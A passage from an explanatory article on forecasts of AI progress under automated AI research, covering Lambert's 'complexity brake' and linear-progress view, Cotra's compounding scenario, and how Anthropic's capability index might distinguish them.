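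Agents are good at improving a single number, such as the loss on a test set, but a useful model has to do well on many measures at once. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance without damaging other abilities. A lower loss also doesn't guarantee a more useful model. An automated researcher that doubled data efficiency on a fixed test might therefore produce a much smaller gain in the next commercial system. Lambert borrows the idea of a "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder.

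In March 2026, seven months before METR finished its work, Lambert predicted that progress would be closer to linear than exponential. A single doubling of the rate does not contradict that prediction, because progress could speed up once and then continue at a constant rate. Nostalgebraist's explanation implies the same pattern. Cotra points out that if the acceleration instead compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

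These predictions differ enough that results from the next few generations of models could be used to tell them apart. Anthropic's index has recently risen by about 29 points a year, or seven points a quarter. Compounding would make the gains steadily larger, while a shortage of data or experiments would make them smaller. The result will be hard to interpret because Anthropic's models already score close to the maximum on a growing number of the index's benchmarks.
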